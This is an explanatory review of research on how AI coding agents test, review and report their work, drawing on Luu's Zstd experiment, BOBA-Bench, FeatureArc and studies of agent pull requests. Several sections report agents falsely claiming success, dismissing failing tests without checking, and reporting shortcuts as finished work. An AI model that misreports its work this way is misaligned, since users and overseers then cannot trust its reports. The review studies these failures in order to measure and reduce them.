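| Property-based testing, with the library QuickCheck | Checks a general rule on many generated inputs | 63 agents checked only one rule |
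| Fuzzing | Feeds the program random input to make it fail | 10 agents generated properly structured input, and half of them found real bugs |
| Differential testing | Compares two implementations on the same input | 135 agents compared something, but none wrote two complete programs |
| Mutation testing | Breaks the program on purpose to see whether the tests fail | Most agents wrote ordinary tests and rarely broke anything |
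| TLA+ | Checks a model of the design | 159 agents built a model, but Luu found no case where this led to a change in the Rust code |
| Kani | Checks the Rust code itself against stated conditions | One agent found a bug that was not trivial |

An agent can follow an instruction to fuzz a program and gain almost nothing. Compressed data in the Zstd format begins with a fixed four-byte marker, which random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer that sends random bytes therefore keeps testing the same rejection of invalid input. To reach the difficult parts of the program, it has to generate input that is mostly valid but unusual in a few respects.

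With rstest, a library for sharing test set-ups, agents wrote their usual unit tests inside the framework. With Verus, a tool that can prove that Rust code meets a specification, they proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. In one proof, the agent assumed that three numbers lay between zero and a limit, then proved that two of them did.

Proptest, another library for property-based testing, may be an exception. When a random input makes a test fail, the library searches for a simpler input that also fails, which sometimes helped agents find the cause. Agents told to use property-based testing, but not which library to use, all chose proptest, so Luu accidentally tested it twice, and it scored well above average both times. QuickCheck and Hegel, which support the same technique, scored below average, so the technique alone does not explain proptest's success.

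None of this shows that the techniques are ineffective in skilled hands. In an earlier essay, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes ten years at a chip company that ran randomly generated tests on about 1,000 machines and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu acknowledges a bias towards this kind of testing. Luu also reports that fuzzers written by language models usually find real bugs within minutes but miss basic kinds of input unless a person directs them.

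### Test-driven development

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a test, confirms that it fails (red), and then writes the code that makes it pass (green). Seeing the test fail first rules out tests that would pass even without the new code. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison (2026) recommends the instruction "Use red/green TDD" as a short way to get better results from an agent.

Luu had predicted, with only 55% confidence, that TDD would do badly. The TDD instruction clearly changed the agents' behavior. They wrote twice as many tests, and 67 of the 160 had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, compared with none of the agents without an instruction, but only a few worked in the small steps TDD prescribes. TDD also did badly in a second experiment, in which agents implemented the email protocol IMAP.

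The additional tests often missed the difficult cases. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a small table in front that gives the lengths of the first three. TDD agents wrote more tests of this feature than agents without an instruction, but their programs failed the hidden test for it more often. Many of their tests used four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still return the right data.

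Yossi Kreinin, who commented on Luu's draft, suggested that someone who hasn't written the code yet knows less about which parts will be hard. This is plausible, but agents told to use Verus, which were not working test-first, made the same mistake with the four streams. Luu doesn't know why either group wrote worse tests.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) independently tested a TDD prompt on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the small open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. The share of solved tasks stayed at 31% with the prompt, but the share of existing tests that the agents' changes broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the agent also received a map showing which tests belonged to which source files, that share fell to 1.82%.

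Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told which tests to check more than how to do TDD. Their results support this only weakly, because a few changes caused most of the broken tests. With the TDD prompt, three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 broken tests. With the prompt, 25 changes broke at least one test, compared with 26 without it. With the map, the agent submitted nothing for those three tasks, which explains part of the improvement.

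TDD also depends on accurate test verdicts. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system in which one agent develops a web application and another tests it. When Qwen3.5 was the tester, its wrong verdicts led the developer agent to make unnecessary repairs. The tester alternately passed and failed features that worked, and the agents used up their feedback budget before they reached the real defects.

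### Two mistakes that tests missed

Two mistakes in the Zstd programs show how an agent can test exactly the right place and learn nothing.

The first concerns the order of bits, the zeros and ones that make up a file. Zstd represents common symbols with fewer bits than rare ones, using a table of numbered states. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) explains why part of the data ends up backwards. Each symbol has one or more states, and each state can lead only to certain others. To encode C followed by D, the compressor must choose a state for C that can lead to D's state, so it must choose D's state first. It therefore encodes the symbols from last to first, and the decompressor has to read the bits in reverse, starting at the end of the data.

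Many agents read them forwards. A test can catch this mistake if its data changes when reversed, as `1101` does when it becomes `1011`. No test can catch it with a palindrome such as `0110`, which is the same in both directions. Several agents chose palindromes as test data. One of them had listed bit order as a risk, worked out the answer separately and reviewed its code, but its program was still wrong.

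The other mistake is in a formula from the specification. A compressed block consists largely of sequences, which tell the decompressor to output some new bytes and then copy some earlier ones. For blocks with at least 32,512 sequences, the program calculates their number from two bytes of the file:

```
correct:  byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
wrong:    byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

Here `<< 8` multiplies by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. The symbol `|` is a bitwise OR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever either has a 1. This gives the same result as addition unless both numbers have a 1 in the same position, in which case addition carries a digit and OR does not. Many agents wrote the version with OR.

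| byte1 | byte2 | Addition | Bitwise OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32,513 | 32,513 |
| 1 | 1 | 32,769 | 32,513 |
| 1 | 128 | 65,281 | 65,281 |

The two formulas give the same result only when `byte2` is 0 or 128, so a test with `byte2 = 0`, the simplest choice, passes with either one. Any of the other 254 values could expose the mistake, but only if the test contains the correct result. An agent that mistakenly uses OR in the formula will calculate 32,513 for `byte1 = 1` and `byte2 = 1` and write that number into the test, which will then accept the wrong program and reject a correct one.

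This is a shared error, in which the code and the test agree because they come from the same misunderstanding. The shop's third test, which gave a member free shipping on an order of 46.80 euros, had the same defect. Better inputs don't catch a shared error. An agent that misunderstands the bit order could replace `0110` with `1101` and still write the result of reading it forwards as the expected result.

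Checking one part of a program against another does not reveal a misunderstanding that both parts share. A common test compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original. If the agent wrote both the compressor and the decompressor with the bits in the wrong order, this test passes, but the program cannot read files from other Zstd software. Differential testing, in which agents wrote a second version of a calculation to compare with the first, failed too, since they tended to repeat their mistakes.

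Mocks can also hide a misunderstanding. A mock stands in for a real component, such as a payment service, and returns whatever the test's author thinks the component would return. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agent commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors' commits that changed tests.

### How often code misleads its own tests

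Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of shared errors. They collected faulty solutions to small Python problems and had five models write tests for them, both in a conversation that already contained the faulty code and in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while those written in a new conversation detected 25%. The difference was statistically significant for every model. Both rates are low partly because the team chose faults that were hard to detect.

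More tests did not close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and also had to verify its tests through a series of questions, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they detected fewer faults than those based on the description alone. Almost all the test sets ran more than 90% of the lines of code, so untested lines do not explain the difference. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the others, but they more often checked for the correct result.

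*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports the same pattern with real bugs from Java projects. One bug made a comparison return "not equal" for two pieces of text that had the same content but were stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "not equal".

Eleven models wrote tests for 318 faulty methods and for the repaired versions:

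| Code shown to the model | Tests that require the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The repaired code is not available in practice, so Zhao and colleagues instead had the model describe what the faulty code was probably meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The share of tests that caught the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. The share was only 3.17% when the model saw both the description and the code, and 2.52% when it saw neither. The improvement therefore required both hiding the code and supplying a description.

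These results don't contradict Luu's, although they seem to support writing tests first. Both teams measured whether tests detect faults, while Luu measured whether the finished program was correct. Both teams also hid the faulty code from the model. A TDD agent writes its tests and code in one conversation, so if it misreads the specification, it can put the same mistake in the test and then in the code.

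Separating the two does not fully solve the problem, since a model can misread the same sentence twice. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models' tests detected at most about 30% of faults in generated code, even when the researchers supplied an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the faults. The models still had to work out the correct results, and often failed.

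### When somebody else chooses the target

Formal proof tools did little for Luu's agents, but they have worked well on the same format. ImperialViolet's author wrote a Zstd decompressor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The author chose what to prove about the table of states. One requirement was that, for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. Several language models could then prove the complete statement in about 20 minutes, but had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

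Luu's agents also had Lean in one condition, but they had to decide what to prove, and mostly chose simple arithmetic. The difference suggests that choosing a property was harder for them than proving it. Even a strong proof establishes only the property it states, so the proof about the table would still hold if the program read the bits in the wrong direction.

Training can also improve a model's tests. Luu wondered why AI companies had apparently not trained their models to test well. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to do this. During training, the harness created broken variants of the agent's fix and gave the agent more reward if its test failed on them. This is mutation testing, but the harness breaks the code, so the agent does not have to remember to do it.

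Before this training, the typical test contained no assertions, so it could not reject a wrong result. Afterwards it contained 11. The share of incorrect fixes that the tests accepted fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. Training that rewarded only correct fixes raised the share of solved tasks to 39.6%, so less than half of the gain came from the reward for better tests. The trained model's tests still accepted about a quarter of the incorrect fixes written by other systems.

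### Luu's own skill

The highest score went to a skill that Luu wrote in a minute or two, a list of five short instructions aimed at mistakes Luu had seen agents make. Before coding, the agent should identify the parts likely to contain subtle bugs, state plausible misreadings, and find an input on which the readings give different results. For the two-byte formula, that would mean testing `byte2 = 1` instead of 0. After coding, the agent should work out the results for risky parts again in a fresh context, without looking at the program. The skill also tells the agent to generate random inputs that reach interesting parts of the code.

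The skill did not work as intended. Agents that had it almost never used a fresh context, and they did no better on the hidden tests of bit order. The agent with the palindromic input was one of them. The skill still led the other conditions. It may have helped that more of the random tests were meaningful, but the best of 30 similar conditions will usually owe part of its lead to luck. Luu considers the skill a first draft.

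Asking agents to audit their finished code produced mixed results. Of 160 agents, 152 did the audit, and 151 reported a problem and changed something. This prompt scored best at xhigh effort, but was below average at medium effort and considerably increased the cost. Agents often repeated their original mistake in the audit. The 42 that delegated the audit to a separate agent did worse than the rest, perhaps because they were already struggling.

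### How far the results reach

Luu tested one model in one harness, mostly on one task, and described the methods only briefly. Zstd has an unusually thorough specification and requires a lot of work with individual bits, so different tests might work better for a web shop. The prompts were also very short. Luu finds that a few more sentences, written after looking at the agent's work, often improve its tests quickly, but the experiment did not include such guidance.

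Some readers objected that telling an agent to use mutation testing is a poor test of the technique, because a project can instead run an automatic mutation tool and reject the program if too many deliberate faults go undetected. Luu's experiment shows what agents do when the instructions only name a technique.

The set-up may still contain errors. Coding agents built much of it, and Luu had corrected perhaps 100 faults in the earlier comparison of programming languages. In the testing experiment, a few conditions at first appeared to have striking effects, but most of these disappeared once Luu fixed mistakes in the set-up. The published results are still distorted for the theorem prover ACL2, which often ran out of memory. Luu left those runs out, so ACL2's rank above the agents without instructions means little.

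## Twenty requests in a row with nobody checking

Luu gave each agent one large task. In everyday use, a programmer asks for one change after another, and each change builds on the code from the last one. Suppose an agent has misread the shop's rule and gives free shipping to a member who pays only 46.80 euros for the goods. The programmer then asks for a message telling customers how much more they must spend to get free shipping. If nobody has noticed the first mistake, the message will be wrong too, even if the agent makes no new ones.

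Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how such mistakes add up. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for places where developers had changed code and tests together, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write each request from the developers' tests without seeing their code. A chain then runs like this:

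1. The harness opens a new conversation and gives the agent a request and the repository as the previous request left it.
2. The agent edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes, and submits when it considers the request finished.
3. A grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones.
4. The harness moves on to the next request whatever the result, and tells the agent nothing.

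The agent isn't told that it is working on a chain of requests. It can read the code and the version history, but not its earlier conversations.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. An attempt succeeds if the repository passes every hidden test after request 20. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, so a chain that a model completes in six of its eight attempts scores 75%. Strict pass@1 also requires every submission to pass the tests for its request and break no test that had passed before.

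| Model | pass@1 | Strict pass@1 | Attempts with a regression | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
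| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

### Three success rates

It is easy to confuse three figures from this experiment, because each describes the same agents at the same kind of work.

| Success rate | Code the agent starts from | What has to pass |
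|---|---|---|
| About 95% of requests | Code that has passed all hidden tests so far | The next request |
| 66–84% of requests | Whatever the agent's earlier work left behind | The request's tests and those of earlier requests |
| 51% of chains | The original repository | Every hidden test after request 20 |

Most of the drop from 95% to 66–84% comes from earlier mistakes rather than a loss of ability. A request in a chain counts as completed only if the tests for earlier requests also pass, so one unrepaired mistake can fail every request after it. Of 55,545 graded requests, 73.0% left everything passing, 8.6% introduced a new failure, and 18.3% broke nothing new but failed because of the agent's earlier mistakes.

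If each request had a 95% chance of success and a single failure ruined the chain, 36% of chains would succeed (0.95²⁰). The average strict score is close to that, at just under 40%. The ordinary score is higher, at 51%, because later work sometimes repairs an earlier mistake. Between 14% and 33% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later, usually within one or two requests.

Uneven difficulty between chains also raises their overall success rate above the simple product. Suppose each request has a 99% chance of success in half the chains and a 91% chance in the other half. The average is still 95%, but 82% of the easy chains and 15% of the hard ones would succeed, or 48% overall. Chains in BOBA-Bench vary greatly in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains, and no model completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer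 than one chain would have fallen into either group.

Carried failures have the opposite effect. They can't affect the strict score, which a chain loses at its first failure, but they make the repository less likely to recover by request 20.

In chains that had not yet failed, about 3% to 6% of requests produced the first failure, depending on the model. This rate didn't fall as the chains went on, though it should have fallen somewhat because the hardest chains fail early and drop out of the group. Later requests may therefore be riskier, since they have more earlier behavior to preserve.

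### A change that undid the previous one

Of the first failures in a chain, 44% were regressions, and 85% of these broke something that the agent had built for an earlier request. One case comes from cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs. It concerns decorators, lines beginning with `@` that a programmer places above a function to register it or change how it behaves. In simplified form:

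```python
# Request 8: one decorator is enough to register a command
@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...

# Request 9: several decorators together describe one command
@app.command("greet")
@app.argument("name")
@app.option("loud")
def greet(): ...
```

GPT-5.6 completed request 8 correctly. For request 9 it started a new conversation and did the following:

1. It read the decorators and noticed that each registered a command of its own.
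2. It searched the version history for existing behavior that it should preserve, which was a sensible precaution.
3. It found that the previous commit had added the decorators. That commit was its own work on request 8, but it concluded: "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".
4. It rewrote `argument` and `option` so that they only stored information for `command` to collect.
5. It tested the stacked form and ran the project's tests. All 41 tests of the application passed, and it submitted.

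The new hidden test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed because a function with only `@app.argument` no longer became a command. GPT-5.6 never fixed this, and the chain ended in failure.

Request 9 said that the `command` decorator "finalizes registration" and did not mention a decorator used alone, so a careful programmer might also have thought that the new design replaced the old one. Half of the 24 graded attempts at this request passed. Opus 4.8 failed all eight of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 failed none.

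In a real project, the developers' tests for request 8 would normally have been in the repository and would have exposed the problem. In a separate comparison, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for completed requests visible, and the success rates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the next request were 4 to 5 points higher. Part of that gain may come from function names that the tests reveal.

Visible tests can also mislead. In lkml, another Python library, Fable 5 found two failing tests that an earlier request had made obsolete. It changed correct code to make them pass, which broke the work done for two earlier requests. It reversed the damage three requests later.

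Forgetting probably made regressions more common. In earlier runs that kept one conversation for a whole chain, Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% of its first attempts when each request started a new conversation. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 43.9% and 32.5%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that results from the two set-ups are not interchangeable, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a longer memory helps.

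### When the hidden test may be wrong

Because a model wrote the requests, some could leave out something the hidden tests check. To guard against this, Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt the requests starting from the developers' own code, and between them the models solved 78%. Three models then compared the requests with their tests, and the team rewrote each request until all three accepted the same text, or dropped it. No human has yet reviewed the requests.

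Some unfair tests remain. A model that reran disputed failures attributed 795 of all 4,787 new failures (17%) to a test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it. Another model or attempt had passed nearly all the disputed requests, so they were solvable, but an agent can also pass an unfair test by luck. The scores therefore probably overstate the rate of mistakes somewhat. But the tests are fixed and check only what the developers thought of, so they miss some regressions.

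All the projects are in Python, and most are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. Nearly all the changes date from before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen them in training. Opus 5.5 could continue 19% of sampled changes almost word for word, but it did not complete more chains in the projects it had memorized.

### Tests before a miss and tests before a success

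Hardly any of the agents' mistakes came from skipping tests. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions from five models' single-conversation runs and recorded what the agent did before each submission.

| Before submitting, the agent | Silent misses | Accepted submissions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% | not calculated |
| Ran the project's own test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% | 1.44 (0.90–2.29) |
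| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% | 2.56 (1.57–4.62) |
| Saw a test fail along the way | 76.7% | 62.3% | 2.08 (1.41–3.07) |
| Had a passing last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 1.33 (0.91–1.98) |
| Claimed success at the end | 79.3% | 69.7% | 2.26 (1.40–3.71) |

The researchers chose a sample in which half the submissions were misses, so the table can't show how often a submission fails after a passing run. The odds ratio avoids this problem. Among the misses, 78 in 100 had a passing last run, so the odds were 78/22, or 3.5. Among the accepted submissions, the odds were 73/27, or 2.7. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.3. The published figure of 1.33 differs slightly because the researchers made the comparison within each model and then combined the results.

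An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a passing last run is equally common before misses and successes. A useful warning signal would have a ratio well below 1, but the interval here is 0.91 to 1.98, which is consistent with a small benefit at most.

Misses were more common when agents wrote a test, but this doesn't mean that tests cause mistakes, since agents probably write more tests when a request is hard. That tendency could also hide a real benefit of testing, because the misses and the successes came from different requests. Almost every agent ran tests, so the sample can't be used to tell what would happen without them.

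The result was similar across 55,487 submissions by all ten models, this time in fresh conversations. The miss rate was 8.3% after a passing test run and 8.6% overall. Many of these test runs could not have caught the mistake, because the test contained the same mistake as the code.

Sometimes the agent submitted its code even though a test had exposed the mistake. In at least 43 of the 300 sampled misses, a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own results. In *FeatureArc*, the benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test. In 321 of them the agent explained the failure as unrelated to its change or older than it, but it had checked by running the test on the earlier code in only 23.

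### Whose code it is matters less than whether it works

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents struggle in long chains because their own code is hard to build on. They gave each agent the same request on two versions of a project, one with the developers' code and one with the agent's own. Both versions had passed every hidden test up to that point. On average, agents succeeded only one percentage point less often on their own code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points, for Opus 5. The comparison covers only requests that an agent could reach with its code still correct, even if that took several tries, so it may leave out the hardest projects.

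The result was different when the agent's last submission had been a silent miss. The next request then failed its own tests about 18 points more often than after a success. Part of this is a coincidence of difficulty, since hard requests tend to follow hard requests. To separate the two, the researchers gave three models the same requests on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after the agent's own miss | Difference (95% interval) |
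|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |

The broken code accounts for the whole increase for Kimi K3. For Fable 5, harder requests account for about half of the increase, and the rest could be chance.

The same pattern appears outside Python. *FeatureArc* covers Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and its agents kept one conversation throughout. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. At the same stage of the same task, agents passed the tests for new behavior 72.6% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded and 29.0% if it had failed. Even with the earlier work in the conversation, the agent never noticed the error in 94.9% of the stages after a failure. Agents noticed the error 50 times and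 repaired it in 34 of those cases, so finding mistakes was a bigger obstacle than fixing them.

### Reports of success

A programmer who doesn't check the code can rely only on the agent's claim that it works. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared how often agents submitted a change and how often that change worked, using 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five attempts each.

| Model | Attempts submitted | Attempts solved | Tasks with five submissions and no solution |
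|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

These models are older, and submitting a change is not quite the same as claiming that it works. The last column matters more because it shows that repeating a task may not reveal a mistake. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five changes GPT-5 submitted were wrong. Mehta found that these changes resembled each other and concluded that the model misread the task the same way each time. The evidence for this is incomplete because Mehta compared them with changes for different tasks, and any two attempts at the same bug will have something in common.

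Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but the models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined how often agents falsely report success, mainly using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. For example, an agent might tell a traveler that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Such false reports made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but occurred in only about 6% of all conversations because most succeeded. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

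In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result on their own device, only 3% of failures came with a false report. This may be because a customer who can see the problem objects before the agent finishes, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it differed from the rest in other ways too.

Advani also analyzed coding agents that operate apps such as email and payment services. When these agents failed a task and reported an outcome, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The models were old, including GPT-4o, and Advani left out agents that always reported success.

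Code can pass its tests and still not do what the agent reported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done".

But it had uploaded the code to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy, so the code didn't appear in the pull request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated what the work achieved.

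An agent is easier to believe when it admits a problem. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record of what the agent had done, and in all nine the agent said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure was wrong.

Agents seem to rarely take an obvious shortcut and then present it as finished work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each contained a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent configurations never reported success after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The scenarios were few and simple, but the result fits the other evidence, in which agents mostly report success wrongly because they have not noticed a mistake.

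### Models as reviewers

A second model could check each submission before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 pairs of implementations. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong implementation, written by the same model for the same request. Ten models then reviewed each implementation separately, without knowing which model had written it, and could write and run tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
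|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted nearly everything. The GPT models were strict, but GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. They also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'.

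Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but even its rejections would be justified less than a quarter of the time if 8.6% of submissions contained a new mistake, as in the chains, and its error rates stayed the same. It would correctly reject about 2% of all submissions and wrongly reject about 7%.

This was a hard test because the agents that wrote the wrong implementations had already missed the errors in them. The sample excluded mistakes that agents catch on their own, so a reviewer may do better on ordinary code.

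More information helps a model review code slightly better. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 339 changes written by agents. A model had listed the known problems in each change by comparing it with a reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol found 23.0% of these problems with the change and the repository, 25.9% with the coding agent's full trajectory, and 30.4% with a summary that linked the agent's claims to the evidence.

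A reviewer can use a trajectory to decide what to check. One agent was extending cattrs, a library that converts raw data into Python objects and lets programmers replace a conversion with their own function. The agent wrote in passing that its new code would still call these custom functions. The reviewer tested that claim with a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it had ignored the function.

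Models are poor at judging success from the trajectory alone. Advani had five models separate false reports of success from true ones, and scored each on how often it rated a random false report as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident language skewed their judgments. A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns in earlier conversations scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it would need fresh examples for each new kind of work.

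### What one outside verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta then reran the chains with one change. Whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request. It was given a new conversation with the same request and a message that external verification had failed, without details of what was wrong.

| Model | Chains correct at the end | Attempts with a regression | Newly failing tests repaired by the next request |
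|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% → 68.6% | 31.8% → 35.0% | 16% → 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% → 63.9% | 42.1% → 46.1% | 19% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% → 73.9% | 21.1% → 25.7% | 30% → 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% → 44.6% | 41.1% → 50.0% | 22% → 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% → 53.9% | 35.0% → 42.5% | 12% → 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% → 46.8% | 43.2% → 47.9% | 12% → 31% |

Across all ten models, the share of correct chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was statistically significant for every model except the three from OpenAI. Starting fresh on the broken code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the verdict itself.

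The repairs also raised the share of attempts with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent had to fix code it had no memory of writing. The increase was significant for four models. The extra rounds added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

In the single-conversation runs, the next request failed 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Easy mistakes are more likely to get repaired, so the repair itself may not explain the whole difference.

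The verdicts came from the hidden tests, which no user has. A stop hook, which is a check the harness runs before it lets an agent finish, could send the same message, but only about mistakes it detects. A person trying out the new feature could also send it, but would sometimes be wrong. To measure the effect of false alarms, the researchers also rejected some correct submissions at random. On 100 chains, Opus 5.5 completed 69% with no verdicts and 76% with accurate ones. It completed 71% when they rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 67% when they rejected half. With so few chains, only the 67% result is clearly worse than the result with accurate verdicts.

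Telling a model what is wrong helps more than repeatedly telling it that something is wrong. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round. When the message reported only that something was wrong, it repaired 16.8% after one round and 28.8% after four. The more specific message also led to larger changes, and 12.0% of those repairs broke a test that had passed, compared with 7.2% for the less specific message.

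## Agent-written changes in real software projects

In a real project, continuous integration (CI) runs the project's own checks rather than hidden tests, and somebody decides whether to merge the change. Most research on how agents perform in such projects draws on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

Many studies use the same part of AIDev, 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). Agents opened these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, so the agents are old by late-2026 standards. The studies may also agree with each other because they share data.

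### What projects merged

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests. In the table, Devin is Cognition's agent, and Copilot is the agent that GitHub launched in 2025, which does more than the older code suggestions of the same name.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
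|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 38% | 42% |

Across all agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of changes to CI settings, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Codex supplied almost two thirds of the pull requests, so these averages mostly describe Codex.

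The gap between Codex and Copilot is poor evidence about the quality of their code. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that Codex opens a pull request only after its user has approved the change, whereas Copilot can open a draft by itself. A bad change by Codex may therefore never become a pull request. In their sample, half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within about 30 seconds.

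Ehsani and colleagues also counted still-open pull requests as unmerged. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that about 55% of Copilot's closed pull requests were merged.

The choice of projects matters as much. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports a merge rate of 83.8% for Claude Code's pull requests, which is 25 points higher than the rate in the table for the same agent. The paper reports a rate of 91.0% for people's pull requests.

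### Why the rest were rejected

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded in any meaningful way | 228 |
| Another pull request already covered the work | 142 |
| The change failed CI or tests | 99 |
| The maintainers did not want the feature | 24 |
| The implementation was incorrect | 19 |
| The implementation was incomplete | 15 |
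| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

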